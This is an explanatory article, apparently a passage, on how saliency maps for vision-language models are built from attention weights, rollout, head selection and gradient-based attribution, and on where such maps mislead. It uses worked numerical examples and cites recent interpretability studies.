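# Saliency maps for vision-language models: where a model attends when it answers, and how masking and highlighting change it

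## What does it mean for a vision-language model to attend to part of an image?

A vision-language model, or VLM, is a machine-learning model that takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What colour is the cup?", it writes "red". A saliency map scores each part of the image by how much it counted towards the answer. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture.

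There are two main kinds of saliency map. An attention map uses only the model's attention weights, numbers that the network computes as it runs to set how much each piece of input draws on every other piece. An attribution map scores each region by how much it contributed to a particular output. Researchers estimate that contribution with gradients, with word scores, or by altering the image and running the model again. People casually describe both kinds by saying "the model looked at the cup", but it helps to know what the network computes before relying on that description.

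### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs join a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this arrangement, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) treats it as the usual one.

The encoder is typically a vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts the image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. The vectors then pass through several layers of attention, in which every patch can draw on every other. The encoder's output vector for a patch showing the cup may therefore carry some information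 about the table too, so a high score for that patch may reflect more than the cup.

The connector turns the encoder's vectors into image tokens, which have the same width as the vectors that the language model uses for words. It often produces fewer tokens than it receives vectors. In Qwen3-VL, a two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one token. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a larger reduction in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, which divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches down to a 16 × 16 grid of 256 image tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. An attention map over those tokens has 256 cells, even if a program smooths the colours between them, and a small cup may fit inside one cell.

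The image tokens then join the text tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. Not every VLM uses a shared sequence. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested, reads the image through separate attention layers instead.

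The language model writes its answer one token at a time. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, express the step like this, with a_t for token number t of the answer:

a_t ~ P(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1); image, question)

The model draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the question and the tokens it has already written. Each token takes a separate step with its own attention weights, so answering "red" takes one step and writing a fifteen-token sentence takes fifteen.

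### Layers, heads and weights

Attention is the operation by which one token takes in information from others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V collect these vectors for all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. For each reading token, the network takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, which is large when the two vectors line up, and divides it by √d_k so that vectors with many entries don't produce extreme scores. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving attention weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Finally, the network multiplies each token's value by its weight and passes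 the sum to the reading token.

Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If a cup token scores 0.69 higher than a table token, it gets about twice the weight, because e^0.69 is about 2. The weights sum to 1, so any weight that one token loses goes to others, as happens when someone masks a region.

One such calculation, with its own three matrices, is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs and passes each token's vector through a small feed-forward network. The next layer starts from the result. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers of eight heads, which makes 48 sets of weights for every token. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 layers for the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM. Giving "the model's attention to the cup" as one number therefore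 requires picking a head and a layer, or averaging over them.

An attention weight also doesn't account for the value vector it multiplies, so a token can receive a large weight and still contribute very little to the output. Attention sinks, for example, receive large weights whatever the question but contribute little.

### The cup

Suppose the kitchen photograph shows a red cup on a table, with a window and a bare wall behind it. The model has processed the image and the question and is about to write "red". We call the attention weights from this position the answer token's attention weights. For one head in one layer, we can add up these weights over the tokens of each object.

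| Where the weight goes | Attention weight | Score on the heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Table | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Window | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Text | 0.25 | none |

The heat map omits the text because the text has no place on the picture. The weights on the image add up to 0.75, so whoever draws the map divides each of them by 0.75 to make them sum to 1. Mann and colleagues do this too. They average the weights over heads and over the tokens of the answer, then rescale them over the image patches alone. This is reasonable for studying how attention spreads across the picture, but a viewer who sees 0.53 on the cup may conclude that more than half of the model's attention went there, when the figure was 0.40.

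Another head might put weights of 0.04 on the cup, 0.02 on the table, 0.01 on the window, 0.005 on the wall and 0.925 on the text. Dividing the image weights by their total of 0.075 again gives scores of 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. The two heat maps are identical, although the first head put three quarters of its attention on the image and the second put less than a tenth there.

A model may still be using the image when a large share of its attention goes to text. Most language models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the image comes first in the sequence, the question tokens can attend to it, and the answer token can then get image content from the question tokens. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports experiments that cut direct access to the image during the answer but kept everything the model had already computed. On synthetic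 tasks, the cut lowered accuracy if it came before the model had written the attributes it needed, and had a smaller effect afterwards. Even when the model had already written the same words, the effect depended on whether the image had been available while it processed the question. So some of the 0.25 in the cup example could be image content that reached the answer indirectly.

### What "where did it look?" can mean

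Someone who asks where a model looked may want to know which tokens it read. Attention weights answer that, head by head.

They may instead want to know which regions the answer depended on, which requires changing the image and checking whether the answer changes. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic and Li, 2026) defines visual evidence this way, as the set of regions whose alteration changes the model's distribution over answers. The distribution can change even when the answer doesn't. For example, if hiding the cup's handle lowers the probability of "red" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will most likely still answer "red".

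Or they may mean the regions that people would call relevant. Those regions depend on human judgment, so we identify them by asking people.

Different meanings of "attend" can give different results for the same image. Suppose a model is asked the colour of a white cup and answers "white". Its attention weights are high on the cup, and anyone looking at the photograph would point to the cup too. But if the cup is painted over and the model still answers "white", because most cups in its training data were white, then its answer did not depend on the cup. The model relied on a language prior, which is the answer it would give from the text and its training without the image.

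Researchers use the same verbs for different measurements. Xing and colleagues write that LLaVA-1.5 "attends" to a region, but they find the region by blurring parts of the image and searching for the mask that most affects the probability of the answer. Their maps show which parts of the image the answer depends on. Mann and colleagues build their maps from attention weights, which show how much the model reads from each part of the image.

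### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on text models, distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning (faithfulness). A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it shows what the model's output depended on, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with where a person would look. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those of human annotators, according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020).

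In the white-cup case, a map with its peak on the cup is plausible and unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that this combination may be the worst one where an explanation has legal consequences. Nothing in the map would lead a reader to doubt it. A map can also be faithful but implausible. If a model got the colour of a cup from its reflection in the window, a faithful map would look wrong to most people. Xing and colleagues similarly argue that human attention is a poor guide to models, since deep networks often reach decisions differently from people.

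Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. The results of these proxies vary with the task and the model, and the thesis treats validation as an open problem.

### Necessity and sufficiency

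An answer can depend on a region in two senses. The region is necessary if removing it from the full image changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that region alone.

If a street scene contains two identical signs showing a speed limit of 30, a model asked for the limit can still answer "30" when we hide either one, so neither sign is necessary. Each is sufficient, because the model also answers "30" when we hide everything except that sign. Only the pair is necessary, since the model can no longer read the limit when we hide both. A map that scores regions by removing them one at a time would give both signs a score near zero, even though the answer came only from them.

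*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity mathematically. Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, and let f_S(x) be its average output when the features in a set S keep their values and the rest are drawn from a reference distribution. S is sufficient if f_S(x) lies within a tolerance ε of f(x). S is necessary if the average output without S lies within ε of the baseline, which is the average output when no feature keeps its value. This is stricter than requiring the answer to change, because removing S must leave the model with nothing useful. A sufficient set can fail this test when the rest of the input also holds important features, such as the second sign.

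A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy model that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three features at 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output, so x₁ is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because it contributes only 0.4 by itself. Similarly, each cup is necessary but not sufficient for answering "Do these two cups match?", because the model needs to see both. The paper also uses a stricter definition of sufficiency than the one above, requiring the output to stay the same whatever values the other features take.

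In propositional logic, necessity and sufficiency are converses, so if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this does not carry over to causes. A removal test and a region-alone test therefore measure different things, and neither can replace the other.

### Why people want to check

Developers want saliency maps for debugging. Xing and colleagues give examples of LLaVA-1.5 answering counting questions. When the model answers wrongly but focuses on the right objects, the map suggests that it found them and misread them. If the focus is elsewhere, it probably never found them. They also show a correct count with the focus on an irrelevant region, which suggests that the model may do badly on new pictures.

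Ahmed and colleagues observe that the person or program auditing a radiology report or an invoice field often never saw the model's input. A faithful saliency map could show a reviewer which part of the scan a claim is based on.

Some answers do not depend on the image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models about images without supplying any, and the models confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. On six benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without images. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it outscored radiologists on the held-out test by more than 10% on average.

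Training leaves room for a model to answer without using the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, under the standard loss, the best model that uses the image beats the best model that ignores it by only I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. For a question about the color of a cup, this gap is at most 0.47 bits if nine cups in ten are white and the rest are red, and at most one bit if the colors are evenly split. On 46.1% of the questions in their ten domains, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This count is generous, since five models have five chances to guess correctly by luck.

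Other tests give a much lower figure. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, withheld the images from six small open models, whose accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%. They used different models and different questions from Asadi and colleagues, so we can't tell which of the two explains the gap. The task also matters: *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports losses of up to 60 percentage points on some tasks without images and almost no change on others. On one of those tasks, all three models scored zero with or without the images, so an unchanged score is not always a sign of guessing.

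For each answer a model gave, Xing and colleagues completely blurred the image and measured how far the probability of that answer fell. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that are hard to tell apart, the probability fell by less than 30% for a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers. For Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, the share was 3.3%. An attention map for any of those answers would still have a brightest region, because the rescaled scores sum to 1 whether or not the answer needed the image.

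## How is a saliency map read from attention weights?

To draw an attention map, a program has to record the attention weights while the model runs. In practice this limits the maps to models that people can run themselves. The recipe has five steps:

1. Choose the reading token or tokens. These may be the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or one or more tokens of the answer.
2. For every head in every layer, take the reading token's attention weights and keep only the ones on image tokens.
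3. Combine the heads and layers into one number per image token, usually by averaging. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 sets of weights to combine.
4. Put the numbers back on the grid of patches. On a 16 × 16 grid, token 1 goes in the top left corner and token 17 starts the next row.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, blend the edges between cells, and colour the result.

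*Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) applies a similar method to questions about charts, combining all heads and layers and making a separate map for each answer token.

Every step involves a choice that can change the map. A model predicts each word from the position before it, so "the attention for 'red'" can mean either the weights at the position where the model chose the word or the weights of the token "red" once it has joined the sequence. Only the weights at the earlier position can have affected the choice. Averaging over a whole answer also mixes words that need the image with words that don't. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that more heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B focus on the image at "Sub", the start of "Subway", than at "in". The model could work out "in" from the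 question alone.

The same model can also produce different maps depending on whether the program averages the heads before or after rescaling their weights to sum to 1 over the image. The head in the kitchen example has weights of 0.40 on the cup, 0.20 on the table, 0.10 on the window and 0.05 on the wall. A second head might put 0.95 on the text and 0.05 on the wall. If the program averages the two heads and then rescales, the cup scores 0.50 and the wall 0.125. If it rescales each head first, the second head's weight on the wall becomes 1, and after averaging the brightest spot is the wall, at 0.53, with the cup at 0.27.

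Averaging over all layers has a similar problem. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early-layer heads in the LLaVA models put high weights on the image but matter little for the answer. Those heads can dominate the average. The colouring can also exaggerate small differences. Many programs stretch the colour scale so that the highest cell is red and the lowest is blue, even if all 256 cells have scores between 0.0038 and 0.0041.

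### The way back to pixels

Step 4 assumes that each image token has a known place in the picture, which is true for a model with one encoder and a fixed grid. In Qwen3-VL, the four patches that share a token get the same score.

Other methods merge tokens with similar vectors, wherever they lie in the picture. The program then needs a record of which patches went into each token and a rule for assigning the token's weight to them. Suppose a token with a weight of 0.12 stands for six patches of bare wall. Copying the weight to each patch gives the wall a total of 0.72. Dividing it equally gives each patch 0.02, which keeps the total at 0.12 but makes the wall look unimportant.

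Some VLMs cut large pictures into tiles, encode each tile separately, and often add a small copy of the whole picture. With four tiles and a small copy, the cup appears in the tokens of one tile and again in the tokens of the copy. An answer token might put 0.06 of its attention on the cup through the tile and 0.14 through the copy, so a map drawn from the tiles alone would miss most of it. To draw the full map, a program places each tile's grid at its own offset, stretches the copy's grid over the whole picture, and adds the two. Each token of the copy covers more of the picture than a tile's token, so its weight has to be spread over a larger area. The map may also jump suddenly where an object crosses the edge of a tile, because the encoder processed the two halves separately.

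When a model has several encoders, the way to map attention weights back to the picture depends on the connector. If the connector joins the encoders' vectors position by position, the tokens keep their grid positions, but the weight on a token doesn't show which encoder supplied the useful content. If each encoder has its own tokens, each needs its own grid. Some connectors instead use a small set of learned queries that draw on the entire picture. Their tokens have no fixed place in it, so the program has to trace the weights back through the connector's own attention. Kim and colleagues avoided these difficulties by restricting their analysis of image tokens to the LLaVA models, whose encoders preserve the layout of the picture.

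### Attention rollout

Even on a perfect grid, a weight in a late layer cannot be read as attention to the original patch, because by then each token's vector contains information from many other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace that information back to the input.

Rollout starts from the residual connection: a layer adds the output of attention to the vector that a token already has, so the old content stays. To represent this, rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix W and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere:

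A = 0.5W + 0.5I

It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, R = A_L ⋯ A_2 A_1. The row of R for the reading token gives its scores over the input tokens, which always sum to 1.

Suppose a two-layer model has four tokens: a cup patch, a wall patch, a question token and the position that produces the answer. In layer 1, the question token puts 0.8 of its attention on the cup patch and 0.2 on itself, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. The second column of the table lists the answer position's attention weights in layer 2.

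| Token | Weight in layer 2 | After adding the residual | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Wall | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Question | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Answer position | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

After layer 1, the question token's row in A is 0.4 on the cup and 0.6 on itself. The cup therefore gets 0.05 directly and 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 through the question token, for a total rollout score of 0.17. This is higher than the wall's rollout score, although a map of the layer 2 weights would give the wall twice the score of the cup.

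Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared that ranking with the one from attention. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, raw weights in the last layer scored 0.29 on average and rollout scored 0.71, but raw weights in the first layer scored 0.69. On a sentiment model, the last-layer scores against a gradient-based ranking were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

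Rollout leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation, and the feed-forward layers (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*). The wall would therefore still score 0.10 even if its value vector were close to zero. A feed-forward layer can also amplify or erase content after attention has moved it. Rollout also assumes an equal mix of W and I, but in a real layer the attention output may be much larger or smaller than the vector it is added to.

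Another problem is that multiplying many matrices can make the rows of R more alike. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. When κ is 0, all rows are the same, and every reading token gets the same map. In their models, which predict a person's age from measurements of their metabolism, the rows grew more alike with depth.

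Those models let every token attend to every other. In the language model of a typical VLM, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row in R is always 1 followed by zeros. If all the rows converge, they must converge on that row, which puts all the weight on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout would favour early tokens in such models and that the scores would need correcting. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, adapted rollout to a model that writes text about images and found large false peaks on the last two image patches instead. The paper suggests the same restriction on attention as a possible cause. In both cases, the map reflects a token's position in the sequence more than its content.

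Layers can also be added instead of multiplied. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports trying both on charts and choosing addition because it brought out more interesting details. That choice was a judgement by eye, not a test of the maps.

Rollout maps also don't depend on the output. In an image classifier, rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. Raw attention weights have the same limitation in a VLM, because the network computes them before it samples the next word. The map at that position would be the same if the model had sampled "blue" instead of "red".

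### Attention sinks

Attention maps from VLMs often have bright spots on patches of wall or sky that are irrelevant to the question. In their work on attention sinks, Kang and colleagues noticed that these spots stay in the same places whichever word they choose as the reading token. In one photograph, LLaVA-1.5-7B put high weights on the same irrelevant patches for "knife" and for "cup".

They traced the spots to the tokens' hidden states, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the irrelevant tokens had extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector. The marker that opens every text sequence, a well-known attention sink, has extreme values in the same two entries. The relevant image tokens did not. This gives a test for sinks. For a hidden state x with D entries, compute

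φ(x) = max |x[d]| / √((x[1]² + … + x[D]²) / D)

where d runs over the known sink entries. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if φ is at least 20, meaning that one of these entries is at least 20 times the typical size of an entry in that vector. The sink entries differ between language models, so anyone who applies the test to a new VLM has to find them first.

To check whether the sinks mattered, the team blocked the text tokens from attending to them. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. The team also measured how much each image token adds to a text token, calculated as the size of the attention weight times the image token's transformed value vector. Sinks added much less than other image tokens, despite their high weights. On one set of photographs, 90.5% of the sinks lay in the background, compared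 with 82.9% of all image tokens.

Sinks make maps for different questions look alike. Suppose a patch of wall gets a weight of 0.30 for any question. For "What colour is the cup?", the cup gets 0.10 and the window 0.02. For "Is the window open?", those two weights swap. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the wall scores 0.71 on both maps, and the cup and the window share the remaining 0.29. Without the sink, the relevant object would score 0.83 on each map. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens can't attend to the question, so their hidden states are the same for every question about that picture, and the sink test identifies the same tokens each time.

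Kang and colleagues suggest masking the sinks to get cleaner maps, and they move the surplus weight to other image tokens to improve answers. However, deleting every bright spot in the background would be a mistake, because Kim and colleagues found background tokens that contributed to the answer. They suggest that the encoder may store information about the whole picture there.

### Choosing heads

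Using only a few heads can also give a cleaner map. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that averaged maps were sparse and noisy, while a few individual heads, which they call localisation heads, consistently picked out the object that a phrase described.

Their method for finding the heads uses 1,000 pairs of an image and a phrase, and reads the weights from the last text token. It keeps heads that put enough total weight on the image, at least 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It then checks whether that weight falls in one place. For each head, the method marks the cells with above-average weight, groups the cells that touch, and computes the spatial entropy

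H = −Σ P(C_i) log P(C_i)

where P(C_i) is the share of the marked cells that lie in group C_i. If all the marked cells form one group, H is 0. If they form two equal groups, H is 0.69. For each pair, the method notes the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and the heads that appear most often across the 1,000 pairs win.

The team smoothed the maps from three attention heads, added them together and drew a box around the brightest area. On RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs with phrases that describe objects in them, the boxes from LLaVA-1.5-7B matched the true ones 86.5% of the time. Two boxes match if their overlap covers at least half of the area of the two combined. Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to output boxes, scored 87.0%, and the best earlier method without training scored 65.0%. Across ten models, the average overlap with the object's outline was 67.1 with three heads, compared with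 64.5 with one and 58.9 with five.

Both criteria were necessary. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy was 87.2% with both, 23.9% with total image weight alone and 31.3% with entropy alone. Choosing the best-looking heads separately for each image gave 67.4%, because a head's attention can form a neat cluster in the wrong place. Someone who picks the tidiest of a thousand maps can easily make the same mistake.

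Because the boxes come from people, these results concern plausibility and don't show that the model's answers depend on the heads. Kang and colleagues tested this dependence in their paper on sinks. They selected heads that put at least 0.2 of their weight on the image and most of that on tokens other than sinks. On a benchmark about which objects are in a picture, blocking those heads from the image hurt LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance more than blocking random heads did.

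### Whether the model needs the chosen heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested this more thoroughly on Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked heads by how much attention each sent to a known target region and kept the top 100. They repeated this in 12 ways, varying the kind of question, the set of pictures and the reading tokens. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Changing the pictures left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the kind of question left 55, and changing the reading tokens left 49. So which heads are identified as a model's "visual heads" depends heavily on step 1 of the recipe.

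Their necessity contrast score measures whether the model needs a set of heads. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about what a picture shows, block the chosen heads from attending to any image token, and record how far the probability of the correct letter falls. They then do the same with a picture that shows none of the options, and subtract that fall from the first. If the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.76 with the right picture and from 0.25 to 0.24 with the wrong one, the score is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. The fall with the wrong picture was close to zero, so the subtraction did little to rule out general damage to the model. A more important control was to compare each set of heads with randomly drawn sets that had the same number of heads from each layer.

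The results depended on which tokens the attention was read from. Heads found by reading attention from the tokens of a phrase such as "Find the truck" scored 0.116 and 0.126 on the two sets of pictures. The averages for 250 random sets of heads were within 0.002 of zero. Heads found from the last token of the prompt scored between −0.009 and 0.002, and none of those sets beat its random controls. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002. Blocking whole layers, or other heads chosen to cause general damage, gave scores of at most 0.025.

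This casts some doubt on localisation heads, which Kang and colleagues also find from the last text token. But Kadir and Sonntag did not test that exact method, and last-token heads did matter in one of the other models they tried, Qwen3.5-9B, where the heads scored 0.223. A low score also doesn't prove that a set of heads is unused, because other heads may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

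Kim and colleagues found exactly this kind of redundancy. They asked ten VLMs to name the main object in a picture and blocked one head at a time by replacing its image content with an average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit, the raw score that a model gives a word before turning scores into probabilities. So they blocked many heads at once, in many random combinations, and fitted a linear model:

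predicted logit = θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + … + b

Here x_i is 1 if head i is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and θ_i is that head's contribution. The team scaled the logit to run from 0 with every head blocked to 1 with none blocked. The linear model explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every VLM, which is good evidence that the contributions roughly add up. Restoring heads in order of θ brought the logit back to 0.8 with fewer heads than restoring them in order of their attention to the image. A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image.

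The two studies differ on where image content enters the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that it went to the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn and hardly any went to the question. When only those tokens had access to the image, 97.7% of the logit was preserved. Kadir and Sonntag found the opposite in Qwen3-VL-8B. Blocking their best heads only at the question and its options gave a score of 0.140, while blocking them only at the last token gave 0.000. The studies used different models, but the type of question may explain more of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues' question contains no object names, whereas a multiple-choice question lists four objects, and the model can compare each with the picture as it reads. A map drawn from the last token could then miss the comparison entirely.

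Attention weights are better at predicting which image tokens matter than which heads matter. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis by blocking image tokens instead of heads, and compared each token's contribution with a weighted attention map. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation was 0.70, so the map accounted for about half of the variation in the tokens' contributions. Most of the important tokens were on the object, but only some of the object's tokens mattered, and many tokens with high attention weights didn't matter.

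## How do gradients and word scores tie a map to the answer?

*AnswerMap* (2026) points out that an attention weight measures how much the model attended to a patch, but not how that attention affected the output. Attribution maps based on gradients or word scores include the output in the calculation.

### What a gradient measures

A gradient is the change in an output, here the logit of an answer token, per small change in an internal value. If raising the attention weight on the cup by 0.01 raises the logit of "red" by 0.02, the gradient for that weight is 2. One backward pass computes the gradients for every attention weight in the model by applying the chain rule from the output back through the layers.

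Take the head from the kitchen example, which put 0.40 of its attention on the cup, and suppose its weights have the gradients below.

| Object | Attention weight | Gradient for "red" | Weight × gradient | Score on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Table | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Window | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The table scored 0.27 on the attention map but almost disappears here, because attending to it slightly more or less barely changes the logit. The window has a negative gradient, perhaps because the blue sky in it makes "red" less likely. Most methods set negative products to zero, so the map omits evidence against the answer.

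A head's output is the sum of the value vectors times their weights. The gradient for token i's weight a_i is therefore

∂z/∂a_i = g · v_i

where z is the logit, v_i is the token's value vector, and g is the direction in which the head's output would have to move to raise z fastest. This brings in the value vector, which an attention map leaves out. An attention sink with a tiny value vector gets a tiny gradient, however large its weight.

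The gradient calculation treats each attention weight as if it could change on its own, although softmax lowers the others when one rises. If every patch carries the same piece of information, each gets credit for it, even though moving attention from one patch to another would change nothing.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

*Grad-CAM* (2016) popularised gradient-based maps for convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters over the picture. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, F^k, which shows how strongly filter k responds at each position. For an output score y, the method computes

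α_k = average over positions of ∂y/∂F^k

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k F^k)

A filter gets more weight if a stronger response from it would raise the score. The paper applies the method to image captioning, question answering and classification. It reports that the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

The language model in a VLM has no convolutional layer, so researchers who use Grad-CAM there have to choose a substitute. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) applied it to the heads of the last attention layer as a baseline in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. Others apply it to the final vectors of the image tokens, so "Grad-CAM" results in two papers may come from different calculations.

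Chefer and colleagues' own method combines gradients with the layer-by-layer tracing of attention rollout. For each layer, they compute

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where A holds a head's attention weights, ∇A holds their gradients, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. A relevance matrix R starts as the identity, since each token initially contains only its own content. Every layer then updates it:

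R ← R + ĀR

In the four-token rollout example, the question token attended to the cup in layer 1, and the answer position attended to the cup, the wall and the question token in layer 2. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 for the question token's weight on the cup, 1 for the answer position's weight on the cup, 0.5 for the answer position's weight on the question token, and zero for every other weight. The cup gets 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 directly and (0.60 × 0.5) × (0.80 × 0.5) = 0.12 through the question token, for a total of 0.22. The wall gets zero, although rollout gave it 0.10. Unlike rollout, the method can also give different maps for "red" and "blue", because each word has its own gradients.

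Some models keep text and image in separate streams that attend to each other. Chefer and colleagues use four relevance matrices for these: text to text, image to image, and one for each direction between them. The two cross matrices start at zero, because neither stream has read the other yet. When the text reads the image, the update is

R^ti ← R^ti + (R̄^tt)ᵀ Ā R̄^ii

The last factor passes relevance on to the image tokens whose content had already spread within the image stream, and the first factor does the same on the text side. The bars mark a rescaling. Multiplying by gradients tends to shrink the numbers, so the method makes the relevance that each token has gathered from others sum to 1, then adds back the identity. The text may also get back some of its own content, which the image tokens had read earlier:

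R^tt ← R^tt + Ā R^it

A VLM that puts image and text tokens in one sequence needs only the simple update.

The team tested how well the maps picked out objects that DETR, an object detector, had found. Their method scored 13.1 on a standard precision measure, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. These scores are low even though the team accepted a loose overlap and left out small objects. They also measure plausibility, because the maps were compared with outlines that people drew. The question-answering models in the study gave each answer as a single classification, so the method needed only one map per answer.

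### Scoring image tokens against a word

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, take a different approach that needs no backward pass. A language model's output layer stores a weight vector w for each token in its vocabulary. To get the logit of "red", the model takes the dot product of w_red with the final vector at the position that is about to produce the word. The Token Activation Map (TAM) applies the same weights to the final vector f_j of every image token:

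A_j = max(0, f_j · w_red)

A high score means that the vector for that patch points towards the vector for "red". Li and colleagues note that Grad-CAM gives the same map in this setting. The gradient of f_j · w_red with respect to f_j is w_red, so both methods multiply the same two vectors.

The score doesn't show that the patch affected the answer. The vector f_j is an output of the last layer, so no other token attends to it, and changing it could not change the answer. A patch whose vector ends up close to "red" may well have carried that information in earlier layers, where the answer token could attend to it, but TAM does not test this.

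Li and colleagues are mainly concerned that earlier words contaminate the maps of later ones. In one caption by Qwen2-VL-2B, the unrefined map for "fork" also highlighted areas belonging to "plate", which the model had already written. Across random pairs of words, more closely related words had more similar maps, but the correlation between relatedness and the distance between maps was only −0.16, rising in strength to −0.36 for the most closely related pairs. Some of this similarity may be legitimate, since forks tend to lie next to plates.

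To remove the contamination, TAM estimates an interference map, E, from the words of the prompt and the earlier words of the answer. It averages their maps, giving more weight to words more closely related to the current one, and ignores earlier copies of the same token. It then subtracts E from the current word's map:

refined map = max(0, A − sE)

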